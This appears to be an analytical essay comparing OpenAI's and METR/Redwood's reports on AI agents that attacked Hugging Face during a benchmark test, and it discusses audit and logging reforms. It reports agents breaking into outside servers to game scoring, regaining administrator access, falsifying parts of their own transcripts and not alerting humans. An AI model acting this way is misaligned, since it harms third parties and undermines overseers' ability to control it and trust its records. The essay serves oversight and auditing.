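| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity on its own systems. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face. |
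| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its role. |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company did not yet know which model the system used. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events and had reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face breach partly by luck. The alert on July 19 came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. The company says this attack played no part in the breach. Without it, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn about the breach.

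The two companies traced the attack to OpenAI by comparing their records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face, in its own investigation, had also found one of OpenAI's server names and the account where the agents had stored the files.

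OpenAI's first public statement (2026) did not mention the alerts of June 27 and July 5. It said that the company's security team had discovered the activity internally, which could lead readers to think OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face as it happened. OpenAI described both alerts in its technical report on August 26, where it conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

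OpenAI said in a July 28 update that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. That statement was compatible with the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The technical report adds that the separate attack of July 19 involved another internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but with different later training. An auditor could confirm the July 28 statement from the logs, but a reader might wrongly have concluded from it that no relative of Astra had done anything similar.

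### Two reports on the same day

METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, published their joint report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's. OpenAI says the outside investigation informed its analysis, while METR and Redwood relied on OpenAI for their data. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their remit did not include checking its claims.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
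|---|---|---|
| Investigators | OpenAI, with the security company CrowdStrike and outside lawyers | Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher |
| Period | April to July | June 26 to July 13, almost entirely from July 7 |
| Main subject | The sequence of attacks, why controls failed and planned repairs | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation |
| What it adds | The early alerts and details of the attacks on OpenAI's own systems | The number of agents, a different motive and a measure of falsified records |
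| What it leaves out | The prompt and almost all of the agents' messages | OpenAI's safeguards, its response and earlier incidents |

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at roughly $400,000.

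METR found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators also searched for agents that tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. A developer therefore can't rely on its agents to report an incident, even when many of them recognise that they are exceeding their task.

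The two reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal solutions to the benchmark. METR says that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. According to METR, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's scoring software worked, because they wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained the answer.

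METR's explanation is more convincing, since agents that already have the answers gain little by stealing them. The motive also affects which fixes would help. Storing the answers more securely would not have stopped these agents, but removing impossible tasks might have, because METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

It is unclear how many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and that these account for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. That is higher than the 22% of tasks that remain unsolved, so either models solved some tasks in ways the creators did not intend, or the estimate is too high for the version OpenAI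 used.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. METR does not reproduce the prompt either, but reports that OpenAI told each agent to exploit only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail the task. This rules out that OpenAI had simply told the agents to use any means available.

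Hugging Face's record is the only one of the three that began outside OpenAI. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical account, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The company recovered these from logs that the agents left on an outside server, and matched them with logs from its own platform. Its records are good evidence of what the agents did on its servers, but investigators needed OpenAI's transcripts, which include the models' written reasoning, to find out what the agents were trying to achieve.

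### Whether the transcripts were complete

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six.

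With only 15 messages, neither figure is precise. The 95% interval for three out of 15 is about 7% to 45%. OpenAI therefore repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some matches the search had missed, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it found them with a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the main message board during the test. The investigators drew another 100 messages and got a very different result.

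| Result of tracing 100 messages to about 1,300 transcripts | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concluded that agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The difference is activity by those agents that is missing from their transcripts. The interval for 93 out of 100 is about 86% to 97%, which is consistent with the second figure.

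The additional transcripts also changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, and expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its automated search missed some cases. The falsifications it found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

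OpenAI's report appears to conflict with this finding. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use, whereas METR found altered output in the transcripts it received from OpenAI. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log from the one METR received, but OpenAI does not specify which log it means. Checking the 96 transcripts against the log the monitors use could easily settle this.

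The completeness test is limited because the list of messages also came from OpenAI's systems. Some agents communicated outside the message board, although METR thinks this was a small minority of the relevant communication. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the server that held it. METR saw no successful deletions but could not rule them out. A stronger test would be to take a random sample of the actions Hugging Face recorded and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts, because this would not rely on the board.

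### Using AI to investigate AI

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, and more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The investigators had six days on site. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, then read selected passages themselves.

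These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so using it to analyse the evidence was risky. METR saw no sign that it lied, but says it could not be confident of detecting a lie. Running the same searches with another developer's model would have been a useful check, although the two models might share some weaknesses. People could also have labelled a random sample of short passages without seeing the model's labels. This would have produced an error rate for each search, including the one behind the 7% figure,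 without anyone reading whole transcripts.

METR was probably right to use AI, since it says an investigation of this size would otherwise have been infeasible in the time available. Its main counts are less vulnerable to the model's errors of judgement because the investigators could check individual messages and timestamps. Its descriptions of motives and attitudes depend more on the material the model selected.

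### Who controlled the investigation

OpenAI had considerable control over what the investigators could study. It set the period and agreed with them on seven questions, one of which it had requested. The questions did not cover whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May and continued to attack OpenAI's systems after July 13, so the investigation covered only part of what had happened.

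OpenAI also controlled access to the evidence. The investigators could not search its systems and had to request each set of data. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI says it has blocked its own researchers from accessing that model too. OpenAI could redact any non-public information before publication, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 passages.

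METR also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it investigates, because it needs their permission to do similar work again. It acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell what a less dependent investigator would have written.

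In OpenAI's favour, it gave the investigators much more than it had first planned. The original agreement was for a two-day visit. On August 3, METR proposed a broader set of data but said it could publish with what it had if the report described the gaps. OpenAI initially chose that option, saying collecting the rest would take substantial time. It supplied the larger set after further analysis showed that most of the relevant activity was missing. METR also says OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

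The investigators' freedom to publish limitations probably helped. A report saying they had seen less than a third of the attack would have embarrassed OpenAI, so the company had a reason to provide more. The objection that OpenAI selected the evidence is now fairly weak for July 7 to 13, because the investigators tested the final set and published the result.

The objection about scope is much stronger. A nearly complete set of transcripts from one week cannot show how the behaviour developed in earlier training. OpenAI addresses this in its own report, where it found, for example, that attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. But METR was not asked to check that analysis. A later investigation could do so with the same kind of access to the training records.

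METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 looked beyond single incidents and found that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. It includes 44 incidents, but an incident could be included only if somebody noticed it and METR learned about it, so the total depends partly on monitoring and disclosure. The incidents can show that problems recur, but calculating a rate would also require a count of the agents' tasks.

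### Access before an incident

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit can provide. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, with access similar to what outside testers often get now. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust. At the highest, they would continuously verify a company's claims, using methods designed to work even if the company was trying to deceive them.

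METR and Redwood had unusually deep access to transcripts, but their investigation was short and OpenAI extracted all the data, so the investigation was otherwise closer to the lowest level. If OpenAI had removed a group of agents' messages together with their transcripts, tracing messages to transcripts would not have revealed the gap. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but an audit at the highest level would have to be able to rule it out.

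Better log storage would make that easier. Technical resets had erased an estimated 3% to 4% of what the agents did after they found the board. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times from clues such as an agent checking the date. If OpenAI had sent a dated copy of each command and message to a separate system that the agents could not reach, investigators could have recovered the erased activity and checked for tampering.

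If the developer deposited the log's hashes with a third party, the hashes would reveal any later changes to the log. Also depositing an encrypted copy of the log would preserve the original entries. The developer would still decide what to send, so an auditor would need to check occasionally that the deposits were complete, for example by running an agent on a harmless task and confirming that every command reached the third party.

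Investigators may also need access to the model. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, which was a sensible way to prevent further harm. If OpenAI keeps a working copy, a future investigator could rerun the model in a secure setting and change one condition at a time, such as whether the task is possible. The transcripts record the agents' actions, but an experiment like this would be much better evidence of the reasons for them.

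In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to working with embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. These pledges leave open how much access the evaluators will have and what they may publish. An evaluator with access only to finished test results would add little to a system card. One who could read alerts and choose records at random could discover problems before the company had decided which events to disclose.

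The main advantage of having an evaluator already working at the company is timing. METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI 32 days after the first alert on June 27. An evaluator already there might have seen the alert and questioned the advice to let the test continue, or might have reached the same conclusion as OpenAI's staff, particularly after growing used to false alarms. An evaluator who can only advise may also be unable to stop a test, so their agreement with the company should specify whom they can contact if it ignores a warning.

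Embedded evaluators could also run the planted-event tests that a visiting investigator has no time for. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this claim after studying the attack in detail, and it says that hindsight improved its searches for similar behaviour. A fairer test would plant events that differ from the breach and that the monitoring team has not seen. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes to check whether its controls work. If it published how many probes it ran and how many its monitoring caught, outsiders could estimate the detection rate.

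Illinois's SB 315 instead requires outside audits by law. The main weakness of a voluntary audit is that the developer can end it if it dislikes the findings, and a legal duty can prevent this. The duty does not guarantee a useful audit, because the developer might still choose and pay the auditor, or limit the work to written policies. To test whether incident records are complete, an auditor would need the right to sample the raw logs, trace outside reports in them and publish any refusal of access.
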